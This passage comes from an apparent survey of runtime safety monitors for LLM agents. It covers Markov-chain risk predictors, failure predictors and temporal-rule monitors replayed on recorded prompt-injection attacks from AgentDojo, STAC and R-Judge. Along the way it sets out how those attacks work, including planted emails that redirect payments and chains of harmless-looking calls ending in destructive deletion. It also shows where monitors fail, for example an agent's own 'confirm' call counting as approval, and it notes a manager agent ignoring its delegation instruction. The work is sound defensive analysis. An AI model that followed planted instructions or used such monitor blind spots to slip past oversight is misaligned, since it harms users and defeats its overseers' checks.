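To predict failure, Cho and colleagues recorded how often the agent visited each state of the machine, how long the messages in that state were and how often errors occurred there. They added measures of how surprising the run's transitions were and trained a classifier on all of these measurements. The classifier's AUROC on unseen runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on τ²-bench telecom. On ATBench, the only dataset labelled for safety instead of task success, it was 0.894.

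The machine itself seems to add little to these scores. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier with measurements for each state scored 0.813, and one that used only activity counts, pairs of activities and statistics such as run length scored 0.793. If successful and failed runs came from two Markov chains on these states, no test could beat comparing a run's probability under each chain, but this comparison scored only 0.626. Much of the useful information must therefore lie outside the chains, for example in message lengths and error rates.

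This also affects their comparison with ProbGuard, the Markov monitor that relies on facts written by experts. These datasets have no such facts, so Cho and colleagues used the last activity as ProbGuard's state and treated activities common in failed runs as unsafe. On five datasets, this version averaged 0.641 and their own classifier averaged 0.817. ProbGuard's method therefore predicts task failure poorly without expert facts, but the comparison doesn't test how well it predicts safety violations with them.

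They also simulated a monitor that stops a run early if the agent keeps returning to the same states or visits too few different ones. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.904. Stopping every run would score higher, at 0.914, because so many SWE-agent runs fail. These figures imply that the monitor also stopped more than 80% of the runs that would have succeeded.

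A stricter threshold on repetition was more useful because it stopped no successful runs, though it caught only 11.3% of the failures. The test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. On the other datasets, the two-rule monitor did somewhat better than chance for airline customers, slightly worse than chance for retail customers, and no better than stopping every run on SWE-smith.

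### Labels chosen by language models

In *ATLAS*, a language model chooses the alphabet. DeepSeek V4 Flash controlled a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security weaknesses, in 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. The same model labelled the runs with activities, each of which pairs a category of action with a category of result. Alergia learned a separate Markov chain for each computer.

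One of these chains has 57 states and another has 41, more than the 25 that Cho and colleagues needed for 2,000 coding runs. The runs behind these chains had a limit of 20 turns, so 20 runs contain at most 400 steps, or about seven visits per state in the larger chain, which is too few to estimate probabilities reliably. With so little data, Alergia is also unlikely to separate states that have the same label, so the size of the chain probably reflects the number of labels more than the complexity of the agent's strategy.

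The chains are still useful for explanation. One shows that after finding a decisive weakness, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. To make the two larger chains readable, *ATLAS* reduces each to seven states. In one of these, a step that was important for success ended up in a merged group of exploratory steps. The labels omit the exact commands and outputs, although *ATLAS* lists the frequent commands in each category. *ATLAS* proposes runtime monitoring as a future use.

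*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026), from Microsoft, presents a method that needs far fewer runs, only 2 to 10 successful ones, from an agent that operates ordinary programs through the screen. Each screenshot is a state. The method compares images to check whether two screenshots show the same situation, and uses a language model such as GPT-5.1 for unclear cases. It then merges the runs into one graph and finds the *dominators*, the states that every path to the end must pass through. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is not a dominator. A new run passes if it contains the dominators in the right order and ends in the right place, even if it also contains other states.

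Applied to runs A and B, with tool names in place of screenshots, this method would treat `summarise` as essential and both reading steps as optional. It would accept the leak, as well as a run in which the agent summarises a public file, opens a secret one and then sends an email. The method can detect skipped steps, which the last-activity machine often misses, but it is designed to allow added steps, and an agent that follows an injected instruction typically adds steps.

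Sharma and colleagues built a model from 3 runs and tested it on 25 others, 14 of which had failed. Eleven of the failures came from one artificial bug, a missing extension in the code editor VS Code, and the other three came from mistakes by the agent. The model correctly classified all 25 runs as successes or failures, but because only 11 were successful, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 24%. The method was less good at explaining failures. It correctly identified 8 of the 11 software failures as software bugs, but only 1 of the 3 agent mistakes.

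### The same task, many paths

An agent with a small alphabet of actions can still be unpredictable. Dorsch and colleagues studied an agent with only three tools, which search a database, describe its entries and query it. They ran it on Llama 3.3 70B with the *temperature*, which controls randomness, set to zero, and asked it 69 questions ten times each. The agent still combined the tools in different ways, and could write database queries with different meanings for the same question.

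*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) gave an even simpler task to three cooperating agents, also on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents calculated 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 in 290 runs. In some runs, they used a tool for evaluating parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to the expression. In most runs, the manager agent did calculations itself, despite an instruction to delegate them and not to call tools.

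Fournier and colleagues could see this second problem because they defined an activity as an agent paired with a tool. With tool names alone, a multiplication by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculator agent. They also separated choices the developer specified from unintended variation, and used a language model to search the agents' instructions for a matching rule. A state machine learned from the log treats both the specified choices and the unintended variation as normal behaviour.

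*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) also includes the agent in its map of 371 coffee-shop orders. The map shows, for example, that the order agent passed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times.

### Agent, interface or alphabet

A machine may be small and accurate because of the agent's habits, the tools it has to use or the labels the researchers chose. In the machines of Cho and colleagues, the number of states depends only on the labels. For SWE-agent, they grouped 175 commands into seven categories. If they had treated each command as a separate activity, the same method would have produced more than 175 states.

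Fitness cannot show whether an alphabet is too coarse. When Cho and colleagues reduced SWE-agent to two activities that distinguish only who sent a message, fitness was 1.000. A simple failure predictor scored 0.663 with those two activities and 0.659 with 18. But on τ²-bench, removing the tool names lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05. How much detail an alphabet needs depends on the dataset and on what the monitor must detect.

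The interface explains the turn-taking and some of the order among tool calls. For instance, an agent cannot cancel a booking until it has found the booking number. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) tested whether the order of calls reveals such dependencies, using 3,375 travel-planning dialogues generated from templates, where the true dependencies are known. A rule based on how often one call directly follows another had an F1 score of 0.712. Their own rule, which checks whether an argument contains a value that only one earlier call could have supplied, had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943, giving an F1 of about 0.94. A log reduced to tool names lacks the information this rule needs. El Yadouni and Li warn that merging similar tool names can also remove the argument that proves a dependency.

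Cho and colleagues tested four language models on the same tasks with the same tools, so the differences between them show that the language model also affects the agent's behaviour. Measuring the influence of the tools would require running one language model with several sets of tools.

If the interface provides most of the structure, a learned state machine should need only modest updates when a company changes its language model. But it will also be poor at recognising harmful uses of that interface. An agent that follows a prompt injection still waits for each tool's output and sends email with the usual tool, so it may take only transitions already in the machine.

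Finer labels can make the harmful step visible, for example by distinguishing emails to colleagues from emails to strangers, or by recording the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) labels both reasoning and tool calls, using labels such as "conclude success from evidence". It assigned 2,289 labels across 32 SWE-agent runs, about 72 per run.

Finer labels also require more data, because each label is rarer. If one in ten emails goes to a stranger, a learner needs about ten times as many runs to be equally sure of seeing the transition to `send_stranger`.

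## Evidence from Markov models that predict violations

A predictive monitor estimates how likely a run is to go wrong, so that it can act before the agent proposes a forbidden call. The estimate is simple to calculate, but showing that it separates the runs that will go wrong from the others is much harder. In several published tests, a simpler signal than the sequence of states separates them about as well.

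### Risk within a few steps

Dhodapkar and Pishori published SafetyDrift, their Markov monitor, in March 2026. Twelve ordered rules assign each of its 60 states to one of five risk levels. Reading credentials, for example, makes a run "elevated". A run becomes "violated" when the agent has accessed sensitive data, has used the network, and takes an action that it cannot undo. The chain that predicts violations uses only these five levels as its states. They estimated its transition probabilities from 2,375 steps in 285 runs:

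| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Let r_h(s) be the probability that a run now in state s reaches "violated" within h steps. With no steps left, r₀ is 1 for "violated" and 0 for every other state. For longer horizons, the risk is the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

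r_h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r_{h−1}(s′), summed over all states s′

This matrix is easy to work through by hand, because elevated and critical runs both have a 7% chance of a violation at each step. An elevated run that avoids a violation either stays elevated or becomes critical, where the chance is the same. The risk from either state is therefore 1 − 0.93^h. For a mild run, the formula becomes

r_h(mild) = 0.13 + 0.74 · r_{h−1}(mild) + 0.13 · r_{h−1}(elevated)

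| Steps ahead | Risk from elevated or critical | Risk from mild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 45.4% |

The last entry is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.3935 + 0.13 × 0.2519 = 0.454. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3%, and rounding in the published probabilities is enough to explain the difference. The monitor looks up these risks in a stored table, which takes less than a microsecond per step.

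The matrix gives a mild run a higher risk than a critical one because it pools different kinds of task. Mild states occur mostly in research and communication tasks, where every recorded run ended in a violation, while critical states occur in all kinds of task. The label "mild" therefore reflects the task as well as the agent's behaviour. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each kind of task, the higher levels had higher risks, as expected.

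### Why every run seems doomed

Over an unlimited number of steps, the risk p from a critical state satisfies p = 0.07 + 0.93p, so p = 1. The risk from every other state is also 1. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude in their abstract that "every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised", which they attribute to scales that can only rise.

Violation is certain in this model because the chain has no state for "task finished", which makes "violated" the only state that a run can never leave. When a recorded run ends, its last step adds no transition to the counts. A harmless run therefore never stops in the model, and a 7% risk at every step eventually leads to a violation. Rising scales alone would not make violation certain, since an agent could stay at the critical level forever.

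Suppose an agent at the critical level finishes its task on 10% of its steps, commits a violation on 7%, and stays at that level on 83%. The probability p that it eventually commits a violation then satisfies p = 0.07 + 0.83p, which gives p = 0.07/0.17, or 41%. The recorded runs also contradict the claim that a violation is certain, since only 186 of the 357 ended in one.

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge later in the paper that agents finish and stop in practice, and that the risk that matters is the risk within the expected length of the task. But the five-step figures have a milder form of the same problem. They leave out the chance that the run ends within five steps, although the average run has only 8.3. With the invented 10% chance of finishing, the five-step risk from a critical state falls from 30% to 25%.

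### A monitor that matches the task category

For their test, Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated environment, five to ten times each. The tasks included writing to clients, exporting databases and fixing broken code. The monitor receives the category of each task and uses the matrix for that category.

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated risk within five steps |
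|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any state |

The monitor detected 94.7% of the violating test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. Its alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. For comparison, a monitor that flagged every network call, and every execution of code after access to sensitive data, detected 44.7% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 55.9% of the safe ones.

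A rule that ignores the agent's behaviour should match these figures. The rule flags every research, communication and data-handling run, and no others. Across the whole dataset, it catches 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flags 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). The test set has the same mix of categories and outcomes, so the rule should catch 36 of its 38 violating runs and flag 4 of its 34 safe ones, which are exactly the monitor's scores. The rule also gives more warning than the monitor, because it flags runs before the first step.

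The study therefore does not show that the sequence of states predicts violations better than the task category alone. The sequence might still help, for example by avoiding flags on some safe data-handling runs or by indicating when to intervene. Only data handling has enough violating and safe runs to test this, and the test set includes about 16 violating and 4 safe runs from that category. The published scores pool all four categories.

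A chi-squared test rejected the Markov assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one (p < 0.001). Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, and adding the two previous levels raised it to 83.6%. Dhodapkar and Pishori then built a monitor that also uses the previous level, and its detection and false alarm rates were identical to those of the original. They take this as evidence that the extra memory is unnecessary, but one would also expect identical rates if the category decided nearly every verdict.

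The labels are another reason for some doubt, because the definition of a violation ignores the order of events. For example, if an agent fetches a public web page, reads a sensitive file and then permanently deletes a temporary file, the run counts as a violation under the published rules, even though no secret has left the company.

Similar problems can affect any predictor tested on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can rank failed runs above successful ones across a benchmark even if it cannot tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. A runtime monitor needs the second ability because it has to detect whether the agent's current attempt at a particular task is going wrong.

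### What a stricter threshold costs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues published ProbGuard in 2025 and revised it in 2026. In its stove example, three predicates (yes/no facts) define the states: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the time limit. A state is unsafe if the stove is on and the agent has been away too long. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter.

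The test used a simulated household agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, with a Markov chain learned for each task from 30 runs. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The warning included the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, and the agent then decided what to do. The last two columns of the table compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed tasks |
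|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

In the strictest halting mode, violations are rare because the agent does very little. It completes only 10.42% of its tasks, and about 87% of runs end with neither a violation nor a completed task. Halting runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion, so the gap between the last two columns indicates how much the predictions contribute. For halting, that gap is at most 21 percentage points.

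Warnings do much better, with a gap of 46 points. But some of this benefit may come from the reminder rather than the prediction. An agent that receives the text of a safety rule mid-task may behave more safely even if the timing is wrong. The published comparison has no runs with the same reminders at random moments, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

Some of the halting probably reflects sparse data, because ProbGuard's smoothing adds 1 to the count of every valid transition. For example, a state that the agent visited five times might have four valid next states, one of them unsafe. Even if the agent never made the unsafe transition, the model gives it a probability of 1/(5 + 4), or 11%. The probability of staying safe is then at most 89%, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 halts every run that reaches this state.

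Thirty runs are also too few to estimate most risks accurately. If 3 of 30 runs become unsafe, the true rate could be between about 2% and 27%, so we cannot tell from these runs whether it is above or below a 10% limit. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that certifying their household models to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They present the 30-run models as a practical test and do not claim a guarantee for them.

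### Early warnings on the road

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no LLM. The test shows that the method does not depend on how a system chooses its actions, but it is not evidence about LLM agents.

Several traffic laws set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. The monitor handles these with a countdown that starts when the light changes and ends in a violation if the car has not stopped in time. In the product of this countdown and the Markov chain, a missed deadline is another bad state. The table shows how many seconds before each violation the monitor warned, on average, and the share of safe scenarios it flagged at the same threshold.

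| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe scenarios flagged | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes at a threshold that flags every safe scenario, so a warning at that threshold doesn't distinguish unsafe scenarios from safe ones. At θ = 0.3, the monitor produced no false alarms and still warned before every violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. In one it came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the time the monitor needs for each check, about 0.1 seconds.

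In the other four scenarios, the monitor gave between 6 and 16 seconds of warning without flagging any safe scenario. This is ProbGuard's best result in either domain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, and REDriver's warnings were mostly shorter. The comparison would be more informative with REDriver's false alarm rates, because the length of a warning depends strongly on the threshold.

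### Failure prediction with small automata

Safety violations are rare in most public logs, but task failures are common, so researchers have much more data for predicting failure. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 62,227 recorded runs from four benchmarks, with 39 language models. Its main predictor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent neural network. A learned classifier sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 event types based on its text, and the GRU then estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.

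They built a finite-state machine from the same events, using a variant of Alergia. This variant merges two nodes of the prefix tree if runs through them failed at similar rates and the rates stay similar after each shared next event. Each state therefore groups histories of similar risk, regardless of the last tool used.

The GRUs, each with a threshold intended to flag no more than 10% of successful runs, caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. These figures are averages over the prediction horizons. The state machines had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept 90.9% of the GRUs' area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC).

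When failure is common, that percentage makes the state machines look better than they are, because a predictor that gives every run the same risk has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, 80.5% of the test cases came from runs that eventually failed. The GRU scored 0.953 and the state machine 0.920, but a constant guess would score 0.805, which is 84% of the GRU's score. Predicting imminent failure is a harder test, because positive cases are rarer. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, only 7% of cases came within three steps of a failure. The GRU scored 0.556 and the state machine 0.398, or 72% as much.

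The state machine has a more serious problem when it has to raise alarms by itself. In 25 of 72 trained cases, including every one on WebArena, it never raised an alarm, because a machine with few states can produce only a few different risk values. On WebArena, the method had 136 successful runs for setting the threshold and was allowed to flag at most 12 of them, but between 15 and 62 passed through the riskiest state. Any threshold low enough to flag that state would break the limit, so the method set the threshold above every state's risk. The GRU gives nearly every run a different maximum score, so its threshold can be set to flag some runs without exceeding the limit.

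Compact machines, however, worked well on τ²-bench. With a three-step horizon, machines of about 14 states flagged 99.6% of failing runs before the last step. They also flagged 8.7% of successful runs. A designer can therefore check before deployment whether a small machine is fine-grained enough by counting how many harmless runs pass through its riskiest states.

### How much the order of steps adds

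Huang and colleagues also trained a predictor that ignores the order of steps. It averages the text features of all steps so far and feeds the result to an ordinary neural network. In 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, this predictor did at least as well as the GRU. The GRU's advantage was largest for failures within three steps on WebArena and SkillsBench, at about 6 percentage points. The content of the steps seems to matter more than their order. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that activity counts and run statistics predict failure about as well as measurements tied to a state machine.

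Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and Huang and colleagues say that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. Some of the predictor's success may therefore come from recognising tasks that agents usually fail, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* warns.

Other work on failure prediction leaves the same question open. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction, well before monitors that see only the agent's behaviour. They used these predictions to stop failing runs early while keeping a chosen share of the runs that would succeed. The agent has done very little after one round, so much of the signal may reflect the difficulty of the task. *Last Step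 Matters* (2026) found little early signal in standard measures of a model's uncertainty. Compared with the first 70% of a run, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, which helps explain why uncertainty in the middle of a run predicts the outcome poorly.

Stated rules can add information that a learned machine has lost. Huang and colleagues combined one of their machines with a rule that an agent must read something between any two write actions. The machine alone gave a single state a 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. The rule split this state into three:

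| Status of the rule | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|
| Not broken, no write waiting for a read | 9.8% |
| Not broken, last write still waiting for a read | 15.8% |
| Broken earlier in the run | 30.8% |

The extra memory raised the AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510. On TerminalBench, a rule against consecutive format warnings made almost no difference. The combined model is a Markov chain with separate end states for success and failure, so unlike SafetyDrift it does not treat a violation as inevitable. It estimated a 15.2% probability that a run would ever break the read rule, and 16.1% of the test runs did. The forecast is accurate, but "write" is a learned event type that mixes different actions. In one recorded violation, the two "writes" were a reboot and a check of whether a phone could send messages.

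A model that predicts failure well may still be a poor safety monitor. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules about orders, stock and refunds. They found violations in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed ones, so more than half of the violating runs counted as successes. The shop's software rejected a forbidden request in 16 of those 21 runs, but not in the other five. A model that learns only from success and failure would treat all 21 as examples of good behaviour.

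### Learning the states as well as the probabilities

Like SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) depends on people to define its states. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file. AgentGuard then learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs, and each tool call adds one observed transition. A background program updates the transition probabilities and passes the model to Storm, a tool that computes the probabilities of reaching chosen states.

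Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. The states include "collect information", "try to fix the bug" and the final states for success and failure. A low probability of success could prompt someone to step in, and a high expected number of remaining cycles could indicate a loop. The study is a proof of concept and reports no detection or false alarm rates. Evidence in this area is scarce. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard, and mentions AgentGuard as an example from outside its selection.

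In *TriCEGAR* (January 2026), Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues try to remove the manual step. Their program records variables at each tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed, and learns a *decision tree*, a series of yes/no questions about these variables. Each path through the tree ends in one abstract state.

The program chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool. This reduction is called *information gain*. In the office example, the next tool after `summarise` is `send` in run A and `save` in run B, which is one bit of uncertainty. The question "has the agent read a secret file?" removes all of it. The tree could therefore find the same fact that a person chose, if the developer had told the program to record it.

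But this criterion favours questions that help predict what the agent will do, which may differ from the questions that matter for safety. Suppose a careless assistant emails every summary, whether the file was public or secret. The next tool after `summarise` is then always `send`, so asking whether the file was secret doesn't improve the prediction at that point. The tree may merge harmless emails and leaks into one state because the agent treats them alike.

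### Refining states with counterexamples

The second part of the design adapts *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a method from software verification:

1. Check the model for a path that violates the property.
2. Search the recorded runs for one that follows this path.
3. If a run matches, report a real violation.
4. If no run matches, treat the path as a product of the abstraction. Find the state where the path departs from the recorded runs, and split it with the question that has the highest information gain.
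5. Rebuild the model and repeat until the property holds, a real violation appears or no useful split remains.

The last-activity machine for the office assistant allows the sequence `read_secret`, `summarise`, `send`. No recorded run follows this path, so the method would split the `summarise` state by whether the agent has read a secret file, which would remove the leak from the model.

Classical verification can use the program's code to determine whether a path is possible. The refinement here relies on a log, which cannot rule a path out, so it could delete the path that a safety monitor should warn about. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that their check depends on the available evidence and does not guarantee anything about unrecorded behaviour. Their model is better suited to detecting unusual runs than to predicting new kinds of harm.

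A Markov decision process does not specify how the agent will choose between actions, so it gives a range of risks instead of one number. The prototype assumes that the agent makes the best choices available, and computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. After reading a secret, the office assistant can always choose `save`, so its lowest possible probability of a leak is zero, and a monitor that relied on this number would never raise an alarm. A cautious monitor needs the highest possible probability of failure, which Baheri and Wei use in their worst-case bound.

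Koohestani and colleagues implemented tool-call recording, the initial decision tree, construction of the Markov decision process, the two probability queries and a detector for unusual runs. They did not implement the refinement loop, and they left for future work a method for turning general safety requirements into properties of the learned model.

The detector multiplies the probabilities of a run's transitions and compares the result with earlier runs at the same number of steps. Each transition probability is the probability of an outcome given the tool the agent chose, so the score doesn't reflect how unusual the choice was. If the log contains a single `send` after a secret read, and the mail server accepted it, the model gives that outcome a probability of 1, and the next leak of this kind would not lower the score.

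Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 with artificial faults, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The detector found both faults, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance of reading and writing. The researchers suggest that some states were too general and expect refining them to help. They give no detection or false alarm rates, and the artificial faults are not safety violations, so the test does not show whether learned states can predict harm by an LLM agent.

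## Evidence from replaying recorded attacks against temporal rules

Researchers can test a written rule on recorded attacks without running an agent. They convert each recorded run into a stream of events, have a monitor check the stream against the rule, and compare the monitor's verdicts with the dataset's labels. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues did this with three public datasets. Their rules flagged about 70% of the attacks in two of the datasets, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs in one.

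### Where the recorded runs come from

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 629 test cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. In each case, a message planted in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, tells it to pursue the attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment to determine whether the attack succeeded, because a planted message could also fool a language model acting as judge.

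The main results of Kekatos and colleagues come from AgentDojo runs with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, where attacks succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs (28.9%). Current models resist such attacks much better. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), AgentDojo attacks with fixed goals succeeded on the first attempt in at most 2.2% of cases, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's own task succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4% of cases. An attack of this kind may change only one argument of a call the task already requires, which would make it hard to catch with a rule about types of action. A replay of newer models' runs should be feasible, since *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used saved logs from 13 models on the same four suites.

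*STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) presents 483 attacks in which every tool call looks harmless until the last. In one, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, delete the original as a duplicate, and then delete all ZIP files, which destroys the only copy. GPT-4.1 planned the calls and tested them in simulated environments, and Qwen3-32B wrote user messages that would lead to them. The early steps were therefore constructed rather than freely chosen by an agent.

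*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 short records, averaging 2.6 turns of interaction, each labelled safe or unsafe by people. Most records come from InjecAgent, an earlier set of simulated prompt injections. The annotators also wrote some records by hand and made some unsafe records safe by replacing the risky action.

### Five rules about approval

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of the same form, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

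- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending or sharing data
- changing settings or operating a device

A script assigns tools to these types by keywords in the tools' names. For example, it treats `delete_file` as a deletion and any tool with "confirm" or "approve" in its name as an approval. MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic, then checks the resulting events.

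One STAC run consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script ignores the first two calls and records the third as an approval and the fourth as a deletion. MonPoly finds an approval before the deletion and raises no alarm. Every run in STAC is an attack, so this is a missed detection. The agent itself made the call that the script recorded as an approval, and the event stream contains no evidence that a person agreed to anything.

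| Dataset | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the dataset |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The STAC figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. Three other monitors, one with a computer-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC runs as MonPoly. This agreement is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules separate attacks from ordinary work. Detection was low on R-Judge because many of its unsafe records are harmful only in their content, such as bad advice or private information in a message.

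None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the condition "without earlier approval" is always true there. The five rules then amount to a list of risky tools, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would give the same verdicts. The 70.1% is therefore not evidence that temporal rules are better than checks on single calls.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it raised its first alarm at that call. But these figures include alarms at steps the user asked for. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill and a planted message then makes it pay the attacker as well, an alarm at the bill payment counts as an early warning, although the monitor would have raised it without any attack.

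### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 10,000 runs are successful attacks. The rules flag about 70 of them, along with about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs. About 2.4% of the alarms are real, so a person who checks them all reads about 42 flagged runs for each attack found. If only one run in 10,000 is a successful attack, about one alarm in 4,200 is real.

The result depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, which here is 70.1/29.3, or about 2.4. An alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to about 2.4:99. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% with the detection rate unchanged. A sample of 123 harmless runs is too small to demonstrate a rate that low. Even if the monitor had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Showing that it is 0.7% or lower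 would take more than 400 harmless runs without a single alarm.

The rates differ widely between the AgentDojo suites. The last column assumes again that 1% of runs are successful attacks.

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
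| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.8% |

Banking has the highest detection rate but the least informative alarms, because attackers want to move money, which is also what users normally ask for.

The false alarm rates may also be wrong for ordinary tasks, because the harmless runs seem to include 27 in which the agent received an attacker's goal as an ordinary request, such as sending as much money as possible to a particular account. Kekatos and colleagues define a harmless run as a user task without an attack, but they count 25 harmless runs in banking, where AgentDojo has 16 user tasks, and 46 in the office suite, where it has 40. The differences, 9 and 6, equal the numbers of attacker goals in those suites. Their total also matches AgentDojo's 97 user tasks plus 27 attacker goals, minus one harmless run that they excluded.

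The suite figures imply a false-alarm rate on ordinary tasks of between about 14% and 34%. The lower figure assumes that as many of the false alarms as possible came from those 27 runs, and the higher figure assumes that as few as possible did. Even at 14%, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real if 1% of runs were successful attacks.

### Known and unknown payees

Rules that use more of a run's history do better. For example, two banking runs can both call `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, in that order. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays it to the supplier's account, which appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, a planted email asks for a payment to an account that appears only in that email. To tell the runs apart, the monitor has to compare the payee with the earlier transactions.

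Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared before as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking suite, this rule detected 70.0% of attacks, compared with 79.2% for the general rule about moving money, and reduced the false alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0%. In relative terms, detection fell by 12% and false alarms by 45%, so the payee's history helps distinguish attacks from ordinary payments. If attacks make up 1% of cases, the share of alarms that are real attacks rises from 1.8% to 2.9%.

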